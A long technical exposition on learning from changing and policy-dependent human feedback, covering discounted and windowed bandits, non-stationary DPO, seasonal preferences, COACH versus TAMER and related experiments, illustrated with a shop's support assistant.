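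Their guarantees assume that rewards are fixed between change points, and that the developer knows the number of steps T and the number of changes Υ in advance. If B is the upper bound on rewards, a window of 2B√(T log T/Υ) gives dynamic regret of order √(ΥT log T), and a discount factor of 1 − √(Υ/T)/(4B) gives dynamic regret of order √(ΥT) log T. For rewards between 0 and 1 over 10,000 steps, two changes give a window of 429 steps and a discount factor of 0.9965, while 50 changes give a window of 86 steps and a discount factor of 0.982.

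No method can do better than order √T in this setting, so both versions come close to the best possible. Garivier and Moulines also show that any method whose regret grows only logarithmically when rewards are fixed must have regret of at least order T/log T for some sequence of changing rewards. Such a method tries apparently inferior options too rarely to detect when one of them becomes the best.

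Their simulation has three options and 10,000 rounds. Two options have constant success rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The third has a rate of 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it is 0.9. Ordinary UCB quickly found the improved option because it had tried that option too few times to rule it out. After round 5,000, it took very long to return to the 0.5 option. If an option has succeeded in 90% of 2,000 plays, its average falls below 0.5 only after another 8,000 plays at 0.4. The discounted and windowed versions wasted much less time, but their settings were tuned to the known number of changes.

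Counting changes works badly when the standard moves a little every day. Besbes and colleagues instead limit the total amount of movement. If μ_t^k is the expected reward of option k at step t, they require that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_{t+1}^k-\mu_t^k\right| \le V_T,$$

where V_T is the variation budget. Five reversals between 0.8 and 0.2 use a budget of 3, and so does a slow movement back and forth that covers the same distance. The best achievable regret is of order (K V_T)^{1/3} T^{2/3}.

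We can see where this rate comes from by dividing the T steps into blocks of length Δ and making a different option best in each. If the best option is ahead by only about 1/√Δ, no learner can reliably identify it before the block ends, so the learner loses about √Δ per block and T/√Δ in total. Each new block uses up about 1/√Δ of the budget V_T, so the shortest blocks the budget allows are about (T/V_T)^{2/3} steps long. Substituting this length gives a total loss of about V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}.

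Restarting at intervals of about this length is also nearly optimal. Besbes and colleagues use a method called Exp3, which picks options at random in proportion to weights that grow with their past rewards. They restart it every (K log K)^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3} steps, which is about every 250 replies with two styles, 10,000 replies and a budget of 3. If the budget were eight times as large, the restarts would come four times as often and the regret would roughly double.

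Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable regret with this budget is about 840, compared with about 220 for five sudden changes. The budget also allows many changes that are each too small to identify before the next one, and these are harder to follow than a few large jumps. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret.

In simulations with a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew as √T, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. At 3,000 to 40,000 steps, the theory describes the general pattern better than the exact rates.

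Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that versions of UCB with windows, discounting or scheduled restarts can all reach the best rate under a variation budget. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) argues that no window length reaches the best rate on the simpler problem with at most one change, because a short window keeps discarding useful labels and a long one retains misleading ones. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee for windows, which contains a factor that grows as the gap between options shrinks, whereas the newer result takes the worst case over all such gaps.

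### When the amount of drift is unknown

A developer rarely knows how much the teacher will change. In 2021, Wei and Luo proposed MASTER, a method that adapts to whatever drift occurs. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) describes it as a framework that runs an existing bandit algorithm, tests for changes and restarts the algorithm when it detects one. MASTER's dynamic regret is of order √(ΓT) or P^{1/3}T^{2/3}, whichever is smaller, where Γ is the number of changes and P is the path length of the underlying parameters. This matches the best rates for both sudden and gradual drift.

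MASTER has two disadvantages for a system like the shop's assistant. In generalized linear bandits, where the expected reward is a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of an option's features, its guarantee assumes that the options never change, but every customer question brings new candidate replies. MASTER also revisits stored data, and its memory use grows over time.

Lee and Oh's own method, discounted mirror descent, avoids both problems. It keeps only the current parameter estimate θ_t and a matrix H_t that summarises how much information past feedback gave about each direction in parameter space. After each reward, it sets

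$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left\{\tilde\ell_t(\theta)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2_{A_t}\right\}, \qquad A_t=\gamma H_t+(1-\gamma)\lambda I,$$

where ℓ̃_t is a quadratic approximation to the loss on the latest reward, η and λ are constants and I is the identity matrix. The second term penalises movement, most heavily in directions about which past feedback was informative. The method then adds the curvature of the latest loss to A_t to get H_{t+1}. Without the factor γ, the matrix would keep growing and the updates would shrink towards zero, as they do with the step size 1/n. With it, the matrix levels off and the learner stays responsive.

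Each round takes about d³ operations and storage for d² numbers, where d is the number of features, however long the system has been running. However, the guarantee is weaker, with regret of order d^{3/4}P^{1/4}T^{3/4} for gradual drift and d^{2/3}Γ^{1/3}T^{2/3} for sudden changes, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the curve. With P = 1 and a million steps, T^{3/4} is about 31,600, while the T^{2/3} of MASTER is 10,000. Lee and Oh, like most researchers in this literature, assume that the parameters drift independently of the noise in the rewards, so their guarantee does not cover a teacher whose standards respond to what the learner does.

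### Comparisons instead of scores

A dueling bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner picks two options at each step and sees only which one the teacher prefers. The shop's reviewers make the same kind of comparison. Saha and Gupta, Buening and Saha, and Suk and Agarwal have studied versions of this problem in which the teacher's preferences change.

Six reply styles form 15 pairs to compare. If the shop estimates each pair separately and also discounts old labels, it may have few useful labels for any pair. The Bradley-Terry model reduces this problem by giving each style a single score, so a comparison of styles A and B also helps predict how A does against C.

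Pooling comparisons from different times can also make consistent reviewers look inconsistent. Suppose the reviewers rank three styles A, B, C in the first month, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third. If each month has the same number of labels for each pair, the pooled labels favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. No fixed scores can reproduce this cycle, although the reviewers had a clear ranking every month. A developer who finds such a cycle should split the labels by date before concluding that the reviewers are unreliable.

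### Non-stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, brought exponential discounting to the training of language models. They start from a Bradley-Terry model in which the teacher's score depends on the time t:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,t)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1,t)-r^*(x,y_2,t)\big).$$

The aim is a policy that suits the preferences at the current step T, given a fixed set of dated pairs from steps 1 to T − 1. Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, multiplies each pair's term in the DPO loss by the discount factor raised to the power of the pair's age:

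$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right).$$

Here t_i is the step at which the teacher labelled pair i. The most recent pairs have a weight of 1, and as γ approaches 1 the loss becomes that of ordinary DPO. The change adds almost no computation, but it requires a date for every label.

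As an illustration, suppose the shop has 100 weeks of reviewers' labels, with 100 pairs a week. Until 20 weeks ago, the reviewers preferred brief replies by 80 to 20, and since then they have preferred thorough ones by the same margin. With equal weights, the new labels carry 20% of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, they carry

$$\frac{1-0.95^{20}}{1-0.95^{100}}\approx 64.5\%.$$

The weighted share of labels that favour thorough replies is then 0.645 × 0.8 + 0.355 × 0.2, or about 59%. The assistant learns that thorough replies are preferred but underestimates how strongly.

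Giving old labels less weight reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted steps that would give an equally precise estimate. For weights w, it is (Σw)²/Σw². The 100 weeks of labels are then equivalent to about 39 equally weighted weeks. If the reviewers had not changed, standard errors would be about 60% larger than with equal weights.

| Discount factor | Weight on the last 20 weeks | Estimated preference for thorough replies (true value 80%) | Effective sample in weeks |
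|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 20% | 32% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 29% | 37% | 92 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 59% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 73% | 19 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 79% | 9 |

With a factor of 0.95, labels from before a change would keep most of the weight for nearly 14 weeks. A small effective sample hurts most on rare topics. A topic with two pairs a week would have an effective sample of fewer than 80 pairs at 0.95 and about 18 at 0.8.

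Son and colleagues recommend a discount factor of

$$\gamma = 1-\left(\frac{B}{dT}\right)^{1/2},$$

where d is the number of parameters in their simplified policy and B a known upper limit on the path length of the best parameters. More drift calls for a smaller factor. The formula comes from splitting the error in the estimated parameters into two parts. Learning error comes from having few and noisy labels, while tracking error comes from labels that reflect earlier preferences. In their bound, for a long record, the part due to learning grows as √(1 − γ) and the part due to tracking shrinks as 1/(1 − γ). Lowering the factor from 0.95 to 0.9 therefore increases the learning part by about 41% and halves the tracking part.

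With the recommended factor, the expected reward falls short of the best policy's by an amount of order

$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

up to logarithms, where n is the number of pairs. To halve this shortfall, the developer needs 16 times as many pairs. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset with unchanging rewards can reach a rate of n^{-1/2}, for which four times as many would do. The number of pairs per step is bounded in their analysis, so n can grow only if the record gets longer, and a longer record usually contains more drift. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n, which fails for a teacher who changes at a steady pace.

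The proof assumes log-linear policies, in which the probability of a reply depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. It also requires a reference policy whose replies vary enough to cover those features. A full language model does not meet the first condition, and nobody knows B for real reviewers. The shop can therefore use the theorem to understand the trade-off, but not to choose a factor.

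### How well discounting worked in experiments

Son and colleagues' first experiment fits their theory closely. Each simulated prompt had 16 possible replies, and the teacher's preferences depended on eight parameters. The parameters stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually to new values over the next 33, then stayed there until step 100. Each step supplied 20 pairs. The researchers tested the trained policy on 100 new pairs at step 101 and averaged the results over ten runs.

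Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value mattered little. The recommended formula gives about 0.94 here, since the parameters move a total distance of about 3.14. A sliding-window version reached similar accuracy with a window of 33 steps, almost exactly the length of the final stable period, but needed more training. Longer windows that included conflicting labels did worse. These results favour discounting when the developer doesn't know when the change happened.

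In the other experiments, Son and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and trained only small added sets of weights. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the trained model's implied reward is higher for the preferred reply. For the runs on survey opinions, they used questions on global issues with the answers typical of different countries. The labels followed US opinion for the first 33 of 100 steps, shifted gradually over the next 33, and then followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The researchers kept only answers whose probability differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, and tested on questions that were not in the training data.

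NS-DPO with a factor of 0.95 reached more than 60% in all three cases, against about 55% for ordinary DPO and IPO, a related method with a different loss. Even a perfect model would probably miss many labels, because the researchers drew them at random from each country's probabilities, but the figures are still low for a choice between two options. Adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO barely helped.

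To test sudden changes, the researchers labelled 10,000 pairs with one reward model, PairRM, before a change point and with another, ArmoRM, from that point on. The change came at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and the two reward models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the pairs. The accuracy of ordinary DPO fell as the disagreement grew, while NS-DPO stayed above 50%. The two methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, and when there was no change, though with 500 test pairs, a difference of two or three points could be noise.

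The change at step 81 gives the same weights as the shop example above. Old labels make up 80% of the data, so if every preference reverses, ordinary DPO mostly learns the opposite of the current standard. With a factor of 0.95, the new labels carry more than half of the weight. This explains why NS-DPO's advantage grew as the change moved closer to the present.

Another experiment used prompts from a harmlessness dataset, with labels that first rewarded helpfulness and later safety. The two standards disagreed on 70%, 80% or 90% of the pairs. Son and colleagues report gaps of up to 20 points between NS-DPO and the ordinary methods across the experiments with sudden changes. The gaps were largest when the change was strong and recent. With a gradual shift from helpfulness to safety, the gap was over 10 points.

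In the runs with a sudden shift to safety, however, they set the discount factor from the known change point, t_cp:

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_{cp}}.$$

For a change 20 steps before the end, the formula gives a factor of 0.77. It always leaves the old labels with about 1% of the weight or less, so it builds in knowledge of how much of the record to ignore. A developer who learns of a change from falling ratings would not know this as precisely, so the runs with a fixed factor of 0.95 are better evidence of what discounting can do in practice.

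All the drift in these experiments was simulated, by switching between reward models or blending survey results. Real changes may affect some topics and not others, and a single discount factor would then discount good labels on the topics where nothing changed. The language-model runs also did not include a comparison between NS-DPO and a sliding window, so they show that discounting works better than ignoring the dates, but not that it works better than deleting old pairs.

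Reward accuracy is also a weak measure of what users would see. The implied reward depends on how much a reply's probability has risen relative to the reference policy. If training raises thorough replies from 1% to 4% of the assistant's output, their implied reward is higher than that of brief ones and the pair counts as correct, but the assistant would still answer briefly 96% of the time. Testing whether discounting improves the replies would require sampling them from the trained model and having people with current preferences judge them.

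The shop can choose a discount factor without knowing when the feedback changed. It can train a model with each of several factors on all labels except the latest week's, then keep the factor whose model best predicts that week's labels. It should repeat this regularly, because the best factor after a stable month will be too high just after a sudden change.

### Preferences that come back

Some preferences return, but every method so far treats feedback as less valuable the older it gets. Suppose the shop's customers want brief replies in December, when they are buying presents in a hurry, and thorough ones for the rest of the year. With a factor of 0.95 per week, labels from one December have only 7% of the weight of new ones by the next. The assistant would have to relearn the preference for brief replies every year, probably too late for most of the season.

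*Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that follow daily and weekly patterns, such as visiting offices on weekday mornings and bars at night. Its method, HyperBandit+, divides the week into 35 periods, five for each day. A neural network takes the period as input and produces the preference parameters for it, so it can reuse what it learned about Monday mornings the next Monday. A language model also generates artificial interactions to train the system before it serves real users.

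They compared it with LinUCB, a standard bandit method that keeps all its data, and with two methods designed for sudden changes. DLinUCB discards models that a detector flags as out of date, and ADTS tends to discard what it learned before the last change. The data came from a short-video app (KuaiRec) and from people's visits to places in New York and Tokyo. Each score is the total reward relative to that of a random strategy.

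| Method | KuaiRec | New York | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 3.02 | 4.70 | 10.44 |
| DLinUCB | 2.22 | 4.07 | 7.96 |
| ADTS | 1.46 | 2.90 | 6.49 |
| HyperBandit+ | 5.08 | 8.49 | 14.00 |

Both methods that discard old knowledge did worse than LinUCB on all three datasets. When preferences alternate, an average over all periods is wrong much of the time, but it can still be more useful than starting again after each change. The methods also differ in other ways, such as how they explore, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of forgetting.

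The New York and Tokyo data cover about ten months of real visits. The KuaiRec stream is a single week of data that the researchers resampled 16 times, which guarantees that its preferences recur. All the tests replayed logged data, with 24 wrong options added to each correct one, and none showed recommendations to live users.

Shen and colleagues also froze the period-based network at its initial values to measure its contribution. The score fell from 8.49 to 6.57 in New York but only from 14.01 to 13.73 in Tokyo. Dividing each day into five periods instead of one raised the New York score only from 8.41 to 8.47, well within the variation between runs. Longer periods may therefore be enough, and they leave more feedback for each period.

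The shop could apply this idea without a new network by weighting old pairs by season as well as age. In December, last December's pairs might count at 0.8 and last July's at 0.05. This works for changes that follow the calendar. If customers become impatient at irregular times, such as during postal strikes, the shop can instead keep the model it trained during the last strike. When ratings shift, it can check whether that model predicts the new labels better than the current model.

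## Reading feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour

When feedback is policy-dependent, the learner's progress changes its ratings, even if the reviewer's view of which replies are better stays the same. Windows, discounting and restarts don't account for this, because they assume the teacher's standard changes independently of the learner. Discounting, for example, would treat the older ratings as out of date, when the learner instead needs a better account of what each rating means.

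### The virtual-dog experiment

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people rate in this way. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, they rated it on a slider from −50 to 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. Zero meant "do nothing".

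The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. Each dog behaved as described for two walks, then took the alright dog's detour on the third, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers then compared ratings of the first step of the third walk, which was the same in all three groups.

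| Behaviour in the first two walks | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People gave mild praise for a step that followed bad behaviour but punished the same step when it followed alright or good behaviour. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01). Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, which could be fatigue, but fatigue would not explain why one group gave praise and the others gave punishment.

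However, the observed mean of +9.8 is only weak evidence that the true mean is above zero. The researchers' one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Since the median is much higher than the mean, some participants must have punished the step heavily.

The order of the other two groups is also surprising. If people rated only improvement, a dog that kept taking the detour should have scored about zero, and one that had slipped from the best path should have scored lower, but the unchanged dog got the lowest ratings. The difference between these two groups was not significant, so it may be due to chance, or participants may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of punishment. Participants also knew whether their dog was supposed to be bad, alright or good, and this description may have influenced their ratings along with the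 dog's behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ratings depend on past behaviour, but weaker evidence for any exact formula.

### Reward, verdict or improvement

A learner that receives a rating of +5 can interpret it in at least three ways. One is to treat it as a reward and look for behaviour that will earn the highest total rating over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) examined this assumption in a study where untrained people taught a simulated robot. Treating ratings as rewards can go wrong when people praise progress. If a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for steps away from it, the learner can collect unlimited praise by walking back and forth. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which such cycles led to unintended behaviour.

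Another reading treats the rating as a judgement of the action alone. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system based on this idea. TAMER trains a model Ĥ(s,a) to predict the rating for action a in situation s, and chooses the action with the highest prediction. After each non-zero rating h, it adjusts the model to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s,a). It doesn't add up future ratings, because it assumes that the trainer has already considered the action's later effects.

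This made learning fast. Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared an average of about 66 lines. The other methods in Knox and Stone's comparison had cleared five or fewer by then, although the best of them reached hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, making their ratings "a moving target", but did not test this. To handle it, they kept updating the model, which is plain online learning.

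The rating can also measure improvement over the learner's current behaviour. The advantage function expresses this as

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Q is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the current policy π afterwards. V is the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose in s. If each support reply stands alone, Q is the value of a reply to a customer's question, and V is the average value of the replies the assistant currently gives to that question.

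### An example with three replies

Suppose that a curt reply is worth 0 to a reviewer, an adequate one 5 and a thorough one 10. If the reviewer rates improvement, the ratings depend on what the assistant usually does:

| Reply | Assistant is nearly always curt | Gives each reply a third of the time | Is nearly always thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Adequate | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Thorough | +10 | +5 | 0 |

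The adequate reply earns +5 while the assistant performs at its worst and −5 once it performs at its best. Praise for the thorough reply falls gradually from +10 to 0. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to do much the same. Trainers learn to reward rough approximations of the target behaviour until the animal can do better, vary the size of the reward with the improvement, and gradually reduce praise for behaviour the animal has adopted.

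A learner that averages such ratings can unlearn a good behaviour. Suppose the reviewer rates one reply of each type while the assistant is still curt, giving 0 to the curt reply, 5 to the adequate one and 10 to the thorough one. The assistant switches to thorough replies, and once the reviewer is used to them, they get 0. After two such ratings, the average for thorough replies is 3.3, below the 5 for adequate ones, so the assistant switches to adequate replies, although the reviewer has always preferred thorough ones. In this case, a rating of −5 for an adequate reply soon corrects the mistake, but if the shop updates the assistant weekly, its customers first get a week of worse replies.

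The mistake comes from comparing ratings that have different baselines. If the reviewer had rated all three replies again in the same week, thorough replies would have come first. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about TAMER. The best action always has the highest advantage, so TAMER should choose well if its model keeps up with the changing ratings.

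The average of the advantage over the policy's own actions is always zero. If reviewers rated replies purely by improvement over the assistant's current behaviour, the average rating would stay flat even as the replies went from terrible to excellent, so anyone monitoring the assistant couldn't use that average to track its progress.

### How COACH updates the policy

MacGlashan and colleagues designed Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) for feedback that measures improvement. Actor-critic methods combine a policy, the actor, with a critic that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, human feedback takes the place of the critic. After action a in situation s, with feedback f, the update is

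$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)},$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights and α for the step size. The gradient in the numerator is the direction that makes the action more likely. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the fact that rare actions get fewer updates. The feedback then sets the direction and size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. When praise for a learned behaviour fades to zero, the behaviour therefore stays.

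For example, if the assistant is curt 80% of the time, adequate 10% and thorough 10%, the average worth is 1.5, so an adequate reply is rated +3.5. With one adjustable score per type of reply and α = 0.1, a single update raises the probability of adequate replies from 10% to about 16%. If the assistant is instead thorough 80% of the time and gives the other two replies 10% each, the average worth is 8.5. An adequate reply is then rated −3.5, and the update lowers its probability from 10% to about 6%. Both ratings move the policy in the right direction, though they have opposite signs.

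The feedback doesn't have to equal the advantage exactly. It is enough that its expected value is Q minus some amount v(s) that is the same for every action. The effect of v(s) cancels on average, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}\,v(s) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = 0,$$

as the probabilities always sum to one. If a reviewer becomes three points harsher about every reply, the expected update stays the same, though individual updates may be noisier. General harshness could also explain why participants punished the dog that kept taking the detour, and it would do COACH little harm. But customers who rate mainly when they are annoyed do not fit this condition, since how often they respond depends on the reply.

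The real-time version of COACH also has to work out which action a person is responding to. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes between 6 and 24 decisions in that time. COACH therefore assigns feedback to the action from d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent actions, so that one rating can affect several of them:

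$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}{\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e.$$

At each step, the trace multiplies the weight of earlier actions by λ, a number between 0 and 1. The trainer can choose between traces that fade at different rates. In the robot experiment, ratings of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's weight about every 0.45 seconds. A rating of +4 used λ = 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to halve the weight, so that rating reinforced long sequences of behaviour.

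The shop can record which reply a customer rated, so it doesn't need to correct for reaction time. A trace would help with ratings at the end of a conversation, since an early reply may have solved or caused the problem.

### The robot experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing, and a trainer rated its behaviour with a game controller. The five tasks involved a pink ball and a cylinder. Three were simple, such as following the ball. For the other two, the trainer taught a behaviour in parts. In one, the robot learned to approach each object and turn away from it, which made it go back and forth when both were present. In the other, the trainer taught it to follow the ball and then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder.

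COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the other two. It tended to forget in every task, so the trainer had to repeat feedback for earlier behaviour after teaching something new.

The researchers then constructed a scenario to show why. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first gave it many rapid rewards for staying still, which added up to a large rating, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward. TAMER had treated the small reward as evidence that staying still was worth less than predicted, so its estimate fell below the one for moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still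 would have strengthened that behaviour.

This clearly demonstrates unlearning but doesn't measure how often it happens. The trainer was one of the researchers, and he deliberately varied the size of his praise and let it fade, which is the kind of feedback COACH is designed for. People who don't know the algorithm may give feedback that suits it less well.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The "Convergent" in COACH's name refers to a proof that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may be better. The proof requires feedback of the form above, but a trainer can't see the policy's probabilities and has to estimate them by watching its behaviour. The shop's reviewers read hundreds of replies and can estimate them reasonably well. A customer who has read two replies may instead judge the assistant by what other shops offer.

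Shah and colleagues examined COACH under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy, and the action's advantage. They show that COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy because it ignores how much the task discounts future rewards. In their example, one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10 a step later, while the other gives 10 at once. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the slower route is worth 4 + 10γ, which is better only when γ is above 0.6, but COACH takes it even when γ is lower.

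Their variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ and doesn't decay the trace. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, although possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point (a policy where the gradient is zero but some changes would still help). The proof for advantage feedback relies mainly on the fact that later advantages average to zero regardless of the learner's earlier actions, so each action gets credit only for its own advantage.

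According to the abstract, the original COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but according to the body of the paper, it should converge under advantage feedback. The flaw therefore matters most when trainers do not rate improvement. It disappears if the shop treats each reply as a separate episode, because t is then always 0 and the two algorithms make the same update.

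They also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid world, where a program supplied the feedback. E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantage feedback, although Shah and colleagues note that it did well with advantage feedback in other experiments.

### Deep COACH

The original COACH used a simple linear policy with hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended it to a neural network that learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft. This version, Deep COACH, pre-trains the part of the network that processes images and adds a term to the update that keeps the policy from becoming too certain, so that a few ratings can still change its behaviour. It also stores short sequences of actions that end in a rating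 and trains on them repeatedly.

The learner had to find a gold block in a room in one task and walk clockwise around the room's edge in the other. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 ratings. The original COACH often failed to reach the block. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, learned to reach it but needed many ratings before its behaviour began to change, and it often stopped while circling the room. Both deep methods sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered after a few updates, but Deep TAMER sometimes did not. The trainers were again two of the researchers, and there were only three to five runs per task.

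Reusing stored ratings saves human effort but brings back the problem of mixed baselines. Deep COACH adjusts for how much more or less likely each stored action is under the current policy, but leaves the rating unchanged. An adequate reply might earn +5 while the assistant is curt and −5 once it has become thorough. Training on the stored +5 after that change would still make adequate replies more likely. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the lapses in Deep COACH to updates from stored data, though they do not test whether outdated ratings caused them.

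### Comparing ratings within a short window

A developer can keep old ratings if the learner compares each rating only with others from about the same time. In the example with three replies, the thorough reply is always five points ahead of the adequate one, whether their ratings are +10 and +5 or 0 and −5. If each rating is an action's worth minus a baseline, subtracting one rating from another cancels the baseline, as long as it has not moved much between the two ratings.

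Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, apply this to ratings that people give while watching an agent play a game. An earlier method, GUIDE, trains a reward model to predict these ratings directly, so the agent can keep learning after the person leaves. Ji and Chen found that near-identical behaviour at different times often received very different ratings. They attribute this to rising expectations, though inattention could produce the same pattern.

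The method takes a window of ten consecutive ratings, which covers five seconds, and forms all 45 possible preference pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, it labels the pair as a tie. It then moves the window along and repeats the process. Finally, it fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each person's pairs.

The data came from 50 people who each rated an agent for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The agents then trained for another 15 to 50 minutes on the reward models alone. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE did better than GUIDE in all three games. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the short window or the ties. With ratings from all 50 people, Pref-GUIDE did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparing ratings in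 pairs removes a baseline they share, but doesn't help much if the person wasn't paying attention.

A second version handles this by having all 50 reward models vote on each pair. The label is the average vote, so it also reflects how strongly the models agree. This version did best with both groups of people, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat expert-designed rewards. Training one model on everyone's pooled ratings worked better in the bowling game but worse in the other two.

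The shop could use the same idea when it turns ratings into preference pairs. If it pairs an adequate reply rated +5 in January with a thorough reply rated 0 in April, the label will wrongly favour the adequate reply. Pairing only ratings that the same reviewer gave in the same week avoids most such errors. But once the assistant is nearly always thorough, few weeks will contain both kinds of reply, so the shop has to keep trying some other kinds of reply.

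Side-by-side comparisons cancel a shared baseline, but they do not remove every effect of the learner's recent behaviour. A reviewer tired of long replies may start to prefer brief ones, which changes how the two replies compare and not just the baseline.

### A teacher who is still learning

A teacher can also improve during training. A new reviewer who rewrites the assistant's replies may write clumsy corrections in the first week and good ones by the fourth. The shop wants the assistant to match her later standard, but many of the training labels are her early corrections.

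Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, analyse this case. In each round, the learner acts, the supervisor labels every situation it met with the action she would have taken, and the learner updates its policy to imitate her. They measure regret against the labels of the final supervisor, ψ_N, although the learner gets its labels from the intermediate ones, ψ_1 to ψ_N. They prove that

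$$\text{Regret}(\psi_N) \le \text{Regret}(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N) + 4\delta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\|\psi_N(s)-\psi_i(s)\|,$$

where δ is the largest distance between two possible actions and the expectation averages over the situations that the learner met in round i. The first term on the right is the ordinary regret against the labels that the learner received. The second is the price of the early mistakes, which depends on how far each earlier label was from the final one.

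If the supervisor's labels converge, the average penalty per round approaches zero. For example, if their distance from the final labels is about 1/i in round i, the average distance is about 0.05 over 100 rounds and 0.001 over 10,000. If the distance never falls below 0.1, the average doesn't either, however long training lasts.

Standard imitation methods can therefore work with a teacher who converges, even if they give early labels full weight. The bound holds for both static and dynamic regret. To show that dynamic regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, Balakrishna and colleagues also assume that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the situations it encounters. Their analysis requires strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not generally have. It also guarantees only that the learner approaches the final supervisor's standard, so if a reviewer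 settles into a bad habit, the assistant will learn that too.

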